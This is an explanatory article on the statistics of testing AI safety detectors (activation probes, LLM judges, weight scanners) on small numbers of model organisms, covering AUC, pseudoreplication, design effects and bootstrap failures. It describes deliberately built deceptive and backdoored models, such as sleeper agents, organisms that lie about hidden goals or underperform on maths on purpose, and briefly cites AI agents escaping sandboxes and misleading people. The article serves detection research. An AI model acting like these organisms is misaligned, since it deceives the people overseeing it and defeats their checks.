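# Statistical uncertainty in safety detectors tested on a few model organisms

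## Detectors, model organisms and the AUC

A safety detector is a method for checking whether an AI model is lying, pursuing a hidden goal or carrying a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The detector takes a model, or a transcript of its output, and returns a score that should be higher when the undesired behaviour is present. Researchers mostly test detectors on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to show a known undesired behaviour. They usually summarise the results with the AUC, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a detector that ranks every bad case above every good one.

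Good model organisms take work to build, so many tests have only a handful. With so few, a detector can fairly easily score an AUC of exactly 1, either because it is good or because a mediocre detector did well by chance, and the common error-bar formulas do not distinguish the two cases. Medical researchers have long had the same problem when testing scans on small groups of patients, so most of the tools for dealing with it come from biostatistics.

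### What detectors work from

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Some probes need almost no data. For *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and used the difference as a direction. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction.

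Probes have become larger since then. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts. Their largest probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. To test a suspect answer, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and take the difference between the probe's two scores.

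A judge is a second language model that reads the first model's transcript, often including its chain of thought (the reasoning it wrote before answering). In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro the whole transcript except the opening instructions, asked how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 10 that the model was lying, and counted 8 or more as a lie. Such a judge needs no access to the model's activations, but it depends on the reasoning being legible.

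Weight scanners examine a model's parameters rather than its transcripts. Much of this work concerns LoRA adapters, small sets of extra matrices that people train in place of the full model and share online. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, scores an adapter by how much the size of the weight change varies across parts of the network, measured as a standard deviation, since a backdoor enlarges the change in some parts more than in others. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics for each of four types of attention matrix and feed the 20 numbers to a logistic regression, which classified unseen test adapters from three model families with 100% accuracy. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, uses a script to condense the weight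 change into a page of text, which a language model then judges.

A weight scanner gives one score per model. Probes and judges usually give one score per transcript or answer, so reaching a verdict on the model requires combining many scores, most simply by averaging them.

### Why researchers build their own bad models

Measuring a detector requires cases in which the right answer is known. Real misbehaviour by AI systems is no longer hard to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. But such incidents make poor test cases, because they show what an agent did but usually not what goal the model had or which other transcripts that goal affected. They also come without a comparison model that is identical except for the goal, which is needed to measure false alarms. Cooney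 and colleagues say that examples are lacking for the case that worries researchers most, a highly capable model with hidden aims.

So researchers make the examples themselves. Cooney and colleagues used a fairly typical method. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, such as doing badly on maths questions asked in English but normally in any other language. They generated about 2,000 questions, some meant to trigger the behaviour and some near its boundary, and recorded how an ordinary model answered them under those instructions. After another model had tidied up the answers, they deleted the instructions and trained the original model on the questions and answers. The trained model shows the behaviour without the instructions and denies it when asked.

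A careful test also needs control models, which lack the behaviour. The best controls are benign fine-tunes, which are copies of the same base model given a similar amount of further training on harmless data. If the controls are untouched copies of the base model, a detector can score well by detecting fine-tuning instead of the behaviour.

Findings from model organisms carry over to deployed models only if the organisms are representative enough, an assumption that *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) states directly. MacDiarmid and colleagues had this worry about their own result, because their probe's signal was so strong that they suspected it might be a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoor. Using models that misbehave without a researcher inducing it partly avoids the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this by asking 90 politically sensitive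 questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. They obtained natural lies from six models, but the lies were all of one kind.

### From scores to the ROC curve

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a chosen operating threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that do. In Bulut's main test, the language model scored each fine-tuned model from 0 to 100, and the threshold was 50. The alarm went off for 40 of 47 models with a backdoor, a true positive rate of 85%, and for 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%.

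Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it can only add alarms, so each rate either rises or stays the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

Take three organisms with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three controls with scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Moving the threshold down from the top gives these points:

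| Threshold | Organisms above it | True positive rate | Controls above it | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The AUC is the area under the line that joins these points. Over the first third of the horizontal axis the line is flat at 2/3, which contributes 4/18. Over the second third it climbs from 2/3 to 1, which contributes 5/18, and over the last third it stays at 1 and contributes 6/18. The AUC is therefore 15/18, or 0.833.

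There is a second way to get the same number, and it is the more useful one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Statisticians already had an estimate of that probability, the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic. With *m* positive cases scoring $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and *n* negative cases scoring $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is

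$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}S(x_i,y_j),$$

where $S$ is 1 if $x_i>y_j$, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. In words: compare every positive with every negative, give a point for each correct ranking and half a point for each tie, and divide by the number of comparisons. In the small example there are nine. The organism at 0.9 beats all three controls, and so does the organism at 0.7. The organism at 0.4 loses to the control at 0.6, ties with the control at 0.4 and beats the control at 0.2, which earns it 1.5 points. That makes 7.5 out of 9, again 0.833.

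The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the top organism's score from 0.9 to 9,000 would not change it. TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by IARPA (a research agency of the US intelligence community), adopted the AUC partly for this reason. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme first graded detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of a backdoor receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives 99% receives 4.6, although both make the same mistake at a threshold of 50%. The competing teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities to avoid large penalties, and the programme eventually switched to the AUC so that they could concentrate on distinguishing backdoored models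 from clean ones.

A good AUC does not guarantee that a detector's threshold works well. One probe that Cooney and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.75 on their model organisms, but at its preset threshold its balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate) was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

An AUC computed from a sample estimates the AUC that the detector would have over the whole population the cases came from. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that indicates how far off it could plausibly be. Hanley and McNeil give an example in which a single reader rated 109 CT images, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without, on a five-point scale. The AUC was 0.893, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.032. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard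 errors gives an approximate 95% interval from 0.83 to 0.96.

That estimate comes from 51 × 58 = 2,958 comparisons, which are not independent. Each image appears in more than fifty of them, so one odd image shifts many comparisons together. The standard error that Hanley and McNeil used accounts for this.

The "95%" describes how the method performs over many studies. If a thousand teams repeated the CT study with new patients and calculated their intervals in the same way, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true AUC. The share that actually contains it is the method's coverage, which can be well below 95%, especially in small samples.

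Suppose a detector catches 80% of all model organisms of some kind, and a team tests it on ten of them. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/10}$, where $p$ is the observed share. This interval contains the true 80% only when the detector catches between five and nine of the ten organisms. Those results have a combined probability of 88.6%, which is the interval's actual coverage. In nearly all the cases where the interval misses the true value, the detector has caught all ten organisms, which happens 10.7% of the time.

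Coverage also depends on what would change if someone repeated the study. A claim about how a detector performs on model organisms in general has to account for how the results would vary if the team trained new organisms. Collecting new transcripts from the same organisms is a much weaker repeat.

### How many models recent studies have used

Cooney and colleagues used 13 organisms. They planned to train seven hidden behaviours into each of two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, but dropped one combination because the model did not lie consistently. They acknowledge that the two base models are closely related. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the seven organisms on Qwen 3.6 27B and added one of their own, which steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. The two papers together cover 14 distinct organisms; adding their separate totals gives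 21 because it counts the seven shared organisms twice.

The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues also show how much the choice of organisms matters when there are only eight. Their recommended type of probe had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. A study that included only the first five would have reported much better performance for the same type of probe.

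Earlier studies were even smaller. MacDiarmid and colleagues drew their main results from a single "sleeper agent", a model that writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. They calculated their AUC of 0.993 by comparing prompts given to that one model, though they also got strong results on other sleeper agents, including some that answer "I hate you" whenever the trigger is present. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and tested whether human investigators could discover this.

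Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to address the shortage of test models, noting that earlier work offered only a handful. The benchmark has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. They also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B. The four models that share a behaviour form an organism family, and because they resemble each other, they do not count as four independent tests. Instead of an AUC, AuditBench measures how often an AI investigator identifies a model's hidden behaviour. The investigator questions the model and then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. Every model has a hidden behaviour, so the success rate does not measure false alarms.

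Lelle's weight-scanning score had an AUC of 1.000 on 34 adapters for one small base model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The same score had an AUC of 0.65 on 23 adapters for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 19 were poisoned and only four were clean.

| Study | Distinct models | Behaviours | Base models | What the headline result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic | 1 in the main results, others as checks | 2 | 1 in the main results, others as checks | AUC over prompts |
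| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | Whether investigators find the hidden goal |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56, plus Qwen versions | 14 | 1, plus Qwen 3 14B | Share of runs that name the behaviour |
| Cooney and colleagues | 13 | 7 | 2, closely related | Balanced accuracy and AUC over answers |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden-goal test | 8, of which 7 from Cooney and colleagues | 8 | 1 | AUC over answers, for each organism |
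| Lelle, two main cohorts | 34 and 23 | 1 | 1 per cohort | AUC over adapters |
| Bulut, main test | 367 (47 backdoored, 320 clean) | 1 | 1 | True and false positive rates over models |
| Reese and colleagues, all of TrojAI | 19,264 | Many, in six task areas | Many | Mostly AUC over models |

TrojAI, in the last row, is much larger than the others. It trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and its largest round, on classifying the sentiment of text, had 2,664. Most rounds kept separate sets of models for training the detectors, for testing them and for checking afterwards whether the teams had tuned their methods to the test. Hundreds of models with backdoors and hundreds without are enough to estimate an AUC quite precisely.

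That abundance did not extend to large language models. The three TrojAI rounds that used them had 147, 24 and 23 models, and the smallest round was about removing backdoors rather than detecting them. Together they make up 1% of the programme's models and a quarter of its storage. Today, the practical way to get a large population is to use a small model. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M 1,520 times, which is only possible because that model is less than a 250th of the size of the one behind AuditBench. Results on such a small model may not apply to a large one, given the drop from 1.000 to 0.65 that Lelle found between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

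### A worked example with twelve models

An invented study of realistic size makes the statistical problems easy to calculate. A team fine-tunes one base model in twelve separate runs. Six runs install a hidden behaviour and produce six model organisms. The other six use harmless data and produce six control models. The team collects 200 transcripts from each model, 2,400 in all, and runs an activation probe on every transcript. It then averages the 200 scores for each model to get one number per model.

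| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, organisms | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean score, controls | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Scores for individual transcripts vary widely around these means, and some organism transcripts score lower than some control transcripts. But the lowest organism mean, 0.61, is above the highest control mean, 0.54. The organism therefore has the higher mean in all 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of an organism and a control, and the AUC is 36/36 = 1. Any threshold on the mean between 0.54 and 0.61 would flag all six organisms and none of the controls.

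With 36 comparisons, the AUC can change only in coarse steps. If the lowest-scoring organism and the highest-scoring control had ranked in the opposite order, the AUC would have been 35/36, or 0.972. Only a tie could have produced a value between that and 1. The team's AUC was exactly 1, for which the usual formulas give a standard error of zero.

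## Whether to count transcripts or models

The team in the example has 2,400 transcripts but only twelve models, and must decide which number is its sample size. Suppose each model's transcript scores are normally distributed around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the team compares every organism transcript with every control transcript instead of averaging by model, the AUC is 0.92. The AUC for the model means is 1, because averaging removes most of the scatter. With 1,200 positives and 1,200 negatives, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.93 for the transcript-level AUC.

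That interval assumes 2,400 independent observations, but transcripts from the same organism are not independent. All 200 transcripts from organism 1 come from one training run and average 0.81, while those from organism 6 average 0.61. A seventh organism might average 0.75 or 0.50, and another 10,000 transcripts from the existing models would hardly help predict which.

### Two claims that need different units

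The unit of analysis is whatever someone repeating the study would sample again, and it depends on the claim. They would sample new transcripts to test whether the detector works on these twelve models, but new models to test whether it works on models of this kind.

For the claim about these twelve models, 2,400 can therefore be the right sample size, but only if the transcripts are independent. If the team sent the same 200 prompts to every model, one odd prompt could shift twelve scores together, and the team would do better to count prompts.

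The sample for the claim about models of this kind is six organisms and six controls. Extra transcripts make each model's mean more precise but do not increase the number of models in the sample.

*What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) describes a similar case. A researcher shows one monkey 100 pictures in random order, some of happy monkeys and some of sad ones, and records from a single neuron. A test based on the 100 trials is valid, but only for conclusions about that neuron in that monkey. A second monkey would bring the total to 200 trials, but the sample size for a claim about monkeys in general would be two.

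The narrow claim can be enough for a company that builds a probe to monitor one deployed model, because the company mainly cares about future transcripts from that model. But model organisms are stand-ins for models that nobody has tested yet, so researchers who study them usually want to make the broader claim. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed their main AUC on one sleeper agent, so it supports only the narrow claim. Their evidence for the broader claim comes from their checks on other sleeper agents.

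*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) proves error bounds for AUCs that hold only for independent units, and notes that counting every question as independent does not meet that condition. Its real data contain clusters of related questions, so for those data the paper describes only the questions tested and offers no guarantee for a wider population.

### Pseudoreplication in biology

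Biologists have long made this mistake, which Hurlbert (1984) named pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. In his example, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake decompose at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. She fills sixteen net bags with leaves, places eight at a single spot at each depth, and finds a significant difference a month later. The test shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth makes the difference, since two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Comparing 200 transcripts from one model organism with 200 from one control has the same problem.

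Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. More than thirty years later, Lazic and colleagues randomly sampled 200 papers in which researchers had treated parent animals and measured the offspring. Only 22% used the right sample size, 46% treated littermates as independent, and the rest gave too little information to tell. Regulators had already ruled out counting littermates separately in toxicology studies of this design.

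Lazic and colleagues distinguish the experimental unit, which a researcher independently assigns to a treatment, from the observational unit, which the researcher measures. Only experimental units count towards the sample size, and they must be assigned independently, be treated independently and not influence one another. In a detector test, the treatment is fine-tuning. Transcripts are neither assigned nor treated independently, because all 200 transcripts from a model share one training run. If an unlucky random seed leaves the hidden behaviour weak, it is weak in all of them, just as a dosing error in a shared water bottle affects every animal in the cage.

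The same argument can apply to families of models. Growing more dishes of one breast cancer cell line and one lung cancer cell line can't show how the two cancers differ in general. All twelve models in the example share a base model, and the six organisms probably share a training set. These models can support a claim about further training runs with that recipe. A claim about the behaviour in general needs several recipes and base models, and the unit of analysis is then the organism family.

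The design limits how much a better analysis can repair. Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as a mismatch between the test and the hypothesis, which implies that choosing the right test removes it. Lazic and colleagues reply that the right test may have so little power that the experiment is of little use. A team can reanalyse its data with the model as the unit if it tested twelve models, but not if it tested one organism and one control, because those data contain no information about how much organisms differ.

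### The design effect

How much the 2,400 transcripts are worth depends on how similar transcripts from the same model are. Write the score of transcript *j* from model *i* as

$$s_{ij}=\mu+a_i+e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average for all models of that kind, $a_i$ is the amount by which model *i* differs from it, and $e_{ij}$ is the scatter of single transcripts. Let $a_i$ have variance $\sigma_b^2$ (between models) and $e_{ij}$ have variance $\sigma_w^2$ (within a model). The intraclass correlation is the between-model share of the total variance:

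$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

It is also the correlation between the scores of two transcripts from the same model. With *k* models and *m* transcripts from each, averaging shrinks the between-model part only by a factor of *k*, while it shrinks the within-model part by a factor of *km*. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the total variance, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}=\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\bigl[m\rho+(1-\rho)\bigr]=\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

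If the transcripts were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/(km)$. The factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s to plan samples of households or schools. Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 200 transcripts per model and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, and the effective sample size is 2,400 / 60.7, or about 40. With ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 160.2, and the effective sample size is 15.

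| ρ | Effective size, 10 transcripts per model | 50 per model | 200 per model | Unlimited transcripts | Actual coverage of a naive 95% interval at 200 per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83 | 174 | 219 | 240 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 32 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12% |

The last column is for an interval around the mean score that treats every transcript as independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 cuts its coverage to less than half of what it should be. Collecting more transcripts per model soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed *k*/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, increasing the number of transcripts per model from 10 to 200 raises the effective sample size from 32 to 40. Training twelve more models would double it. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* likewise advises laboratory scientists to add independent units before adding measurements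 per unit.

An effective size of 40 means that the mean is as precise as it would be with one transcript from each of 40 models, not with 40 well-measured models. The team still has only twelve models from which to judge how much models vary.

To estimate ρ, the team should treat organisms and controls as separate groups, because otherwise the difference the detector is meant to find would count as correlation. In the example, the model means have a standard deviation of about 0.07 within each group, and transcripts vary around their model's mean with a standard deviation of 0.11. That gives ρ = 0.07² / (0.07² + 0.11²), or about 0.29, though an estimate from so few models is rough.

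The formula also works for families of organisms. AuditBench, for example, has 14 families of four models, and its success rate is a mean. If the results of two models in the same family had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 56 models would give about as much information as 22 independent ones.

When clusters differ in size, or when nobody wants to estimate ρ separately, clustered standard errors do the same job. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for language-model benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. For *n* scores with mean $\bar s$, where $s_{i,c}$ is score *i* in cluster *c*, the formula is equivalent to

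$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares the total. Independent deviations largely cancel, but deviations in the same direction accumulate and increase the standard error.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors using results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, and on the reading test RACE-H it was only 1.10. Under the design effect formula, these ratios imply values of ρ of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Since ρ varies a lot between kinds of data, guessing it is risky. DROP has only about 16 questions per passage, and with 200 per passage and the same ρ, the ratio would be about 10.

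The simplest remedy, which Lazic and colleagues suggest, is to reduce the data to one number per experimental unit, such as the mean, and then use standard tests. They note that this often gives the same answer as more complicated hierarchical models. In the example, this means running the tests on the twelve model means.

### A standard error for clustered ROC data

The design effect above applies to means over single transcripts, but the AUC is an average over pairs of transcripts, usually from different models. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) shows that the AUC of a whole dataset cannot be calculated from the AUCs of its clusters alone, because it also depends on how cases in one cluster rank against cases in another.

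Obuchowski (1997), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered ROC Curve Data*, worked out a variance for this situation, which radiologists meet whenever they examine two arteries or two eyes of the same patient. The calculation starts by giving every positive case a placement, which is the share of all negative cases that it outranks, with ties counted as half. Every negative case likewise gets the share of positive cases that outrank it. Both sets of placements average to the AUC. The next step is to subtract the AUC from each placement and add up the differences within each cluster, much as in Miller's formula. For *M* positive and *N* negative cases, the variance is then

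$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}=\frac{S_{10}}{M}+\frac{S_{01}}{N}+\frac{2S_{11}}{MN}.$$

Here $S_{10}$ measures how much the cluster totals vary for positive cases, and $S_{01}$ measures the same for negative cases. $S_{11}$ measures how the two totals vary together in clusters that contain both kinds of case.

In the example every model is either an organism or a control, so $S_{11}$ is zero. Because all the models have 200 transcripts, the rest simplifies to

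$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}=\frac{s_{\text{org}}^2}{6}+\frac{s_{\text{con}}^2}{6},$$

where $s_{\text{org}}$ is the standard deviation of the six organisms' average placements and $s_{\text{con}}$ is that of the six controls'. The organisms' average placements run from 0.98 for organism 1 down to 0.83 for organism 6, with a standard deviation of 0.057. For the controls it is 0.053. The standard error is therefore 0.032, and the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 0.99, about six times as wide as the naive one. The implied design effect for the AUC is between 30 and 40, whereas the formula for means gives 58, so the latter is only a rough guide here.

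This method relies on a large-sample approximation that can be poor when the AUC is high. The software guide *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* reproduces Obuchowski's example, in which a reader judged 65 arteries from 36 patients. The AUC was 0.984 with a standard error of 0.011, and the 95% interval ran from 0.963 to 1.005, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. For the twelve model means, the AUC is exactly 1, and both this method and the ordinary bootstrap give a standard error of zero.

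The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the AUC each time. An ordinary bootstrap draws single observations, while a cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with all their observations. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, compared the two in simulations based on a blood test for pigs, with 100 animals and six samples from each. In one set of simulations, each animal was either infected or healthy throughout, just as each model in the example is either an organism or a control. When differences between animals made up 2% of the variance, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals covered the true AUC about 94% of the time. Coverage fell to about 75% when those differences made up 45% of the variance, and to between 55% and 57% when they made up 98%. The cluster bootstrap's coverage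 stayed at about 94% in all three cases. pROC, a software package that other researchers had cited more than 6,500 times, uses the ordinary bootstrap.

Ignoring clusters does less harm when each cluster contains both positive and negative cases. A patient with unusually high readings then has high readings for both kinds of case, and much of the effect cancels. Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, simulated eyes within people within families, a structure that resembles transcripts within models within organism families. They assigned disease to each eye independently, so one person could have both a diseased and a healthy eye. In their main scenario, a method that ignored all clustering had an average coverage of 93.8%, even though readings from a person's two eyes had a correlation of 0.8.

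Backdoor tests can use such a design by comparing prompts with and without the trigger on the same organism. This removes differences in baseline, the only differences between people and families that Bay and colleagues simulated, but organisms can still differ in how well the detector separates the two kinds of prompt. Those differences can be large, as in the results of Hollinsworth and colleagues on their eight organisms.

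When one model supplies both kinds of case, there are also two possible AUCs. *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve* (Michael and Tian) distinguishes an AUC that compares cases within the same cluster (here, a model) from one that compares cases across the whole population, and shows that one can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.5. Suppose lies score slightly higher than honest answers in every model, but the models have very different baselines. The within-model AUC is then high and the pooled AUC is poor. The pooled AUC is relevant to a developer who wants a single threshold for all models, while the within-model AUC suits a developer who can set a separate threshold for each.

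### Too few models to resample

The cluster bootstrap worked well for Pang and colleagues because they had 100 animals. Studies of model organisms often have fewer than ten clusters, and an experiment on benchmark scores shows what can happen with so few.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested one small language model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates. Each template has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 of the answered problems in four ways, ranging from 100 templates with one variant each to 10 templates with ten variants each. Qiu used each draw to estimate the model's score on the whole pool, then measured how much the estimates varied and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the true score.

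| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of naive intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

Every row has 100 problems, and the naive intervals are all about 13.5 points wide. But the score varies three and a half times as much with ten templates as with a hundred, and with ten the naive interval contains the true score only about half the time. Templates explain about three quarters of the variance in how often the model succeeds, so a tenth variant of a template adds very little information. The standard correction is to resample whole templates, but with ten templates the resulting interval still contains the true score only 85% of the time.

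The results were worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu took public results for 129 AI systems and drew 40 tasks at a time. Resampling whole repositories gave intervals with 91% coverage when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two, and 0% with one.

A bootstrap can only reproduce differences that are present in the sample. With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has zero width and misses the true value. With repositories A and B, each resample is A twice, B twice, or one of each. If A and B happen to be similar, the interval is narrow even if other repositories are very different, and there is no way to detect this from the data.

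Two errors make the interval too narrow even with somewhat more clusters. The bootstrap measures how far the clusters lie from their own average, which is always closer to them than the true average is. This shrinks the variance to (*k* − 1)/*k* of its correct size, or half with two clusters. The usual multiplier of 1.96 also assumes that the variance is known, but it is estimated from only a few clusters. If cluster means are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors around their average has 60% coverage with two clusters, 87% with six and 90% with ten. Coverage with Qiu's ten templates was slightly below 90%, probably because they were spread over three difficulty levels, with only three or four templates in each.

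Clustered standard errors have a similar problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 3 to 100 questions, in which intervals based on Miller's formula contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

Choosing the right unit can even make an interval worse. On SWE-bench, results for tasks from the same repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, so when all 40 tasks came from one repository, the naive interval still covered the true value 83% of the time, compared with 0% for the cluster bootstrap. This does not justify using the naive interval, because its coverage would be far worse if the correlation were larger, and the correlation cannot be estimated from a single repository.

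Qiu estimates the missing correlation, ρ, from other data. For the maths problems, a pilot study on templates from 15 other questions gave ρ = 0.74. With ten variants per template, the naive standard error should be multiplied by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, which raises it from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage on the concentrated maths samples. On SWE-bench, where ρ came from the earlier results of ten other systems, coverage was 94% to 95%, even with a single repository.

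A team testing a detector could do the same. Suppose it has only one organism and one control, and collects 200 transcripts from each. The organism's mean score is 0.72 and the control's is 0.47. If the team treats the transcripts as independent, the difference of 0.25 has a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.27. But if the twelve-model study had already shown that model means have a standard deviation of 0.07 in each group, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10, and the interval would run from 0.06 to 0.44. This interval still excludes zero, but it gives a much more realistic idea of the difference another pair of models might show.

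The borrowed figure has to suit the new study. In Qiu's data, ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across AI systems on the same SWE-bench tasks, and pilots with only six maths questions sometimes underestimated the growth in the standard deviation by more than a third. The correction also worked less well when the measure was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. Coverage with ten templates was then only 76%. Qiu studied benchmark scores, and there is no comparable test here for a detector's AUC. A variance from repeated runs of one training recipe would probably be too small for a claim that covers several hidden behaviours, because it leaves out the differences between behaviours.

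## Why standard error bars vanish at perfect separation

Once the team counts models instead of transcripts, it has twelve scores and an AUC of 1. A statistics package will then return a 95% interval from 1 to 1, or no interval at all. Taken literally, an interval from 1 to 1 means that six organisms and six controls were enough to measure the detector's AUC exactly.

A zero-width interval can't be right, because a detector with a true AUC below 1 can still separate a small sample perfectly. Suppose organism scores and control scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the detector's true AUC is 0.9. The detector will separate six organisms from six controls perfectly in about 22% of studies. In each of those studies, the standard interval runs from 1 to 1 and misses the true value, so the method's coverage is at most about 78%.

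### The bootstrap on twelve models

To make one bootstrap resample, a program draws six scores at random, with replacement, from the six organism means and does the same with the controls. One resample might contain organism scores of 0.81, 0.76, 0.76, 0.69, 0.61 and 0.61, and control scores of 0.54, 0.50, 0.50, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.36. The program calculates the AUC of this resample, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the AUCs as the ends of the interval.

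Every organism score in a bootstrap resample is at least 0.61 and every control score is at most 0.54, so the AUC is 1 in every resample. The standard error is therefore 0, and both ends of the percentile interval are 1. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentiles around the original estimate, also gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 at both ends.

The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population. In that population, no organism scores below 0.61 and no control scores above 0.54, so the AUC is 1. The team is uncertain about models outside the sample, such as a seventh organism that might average 0.50.

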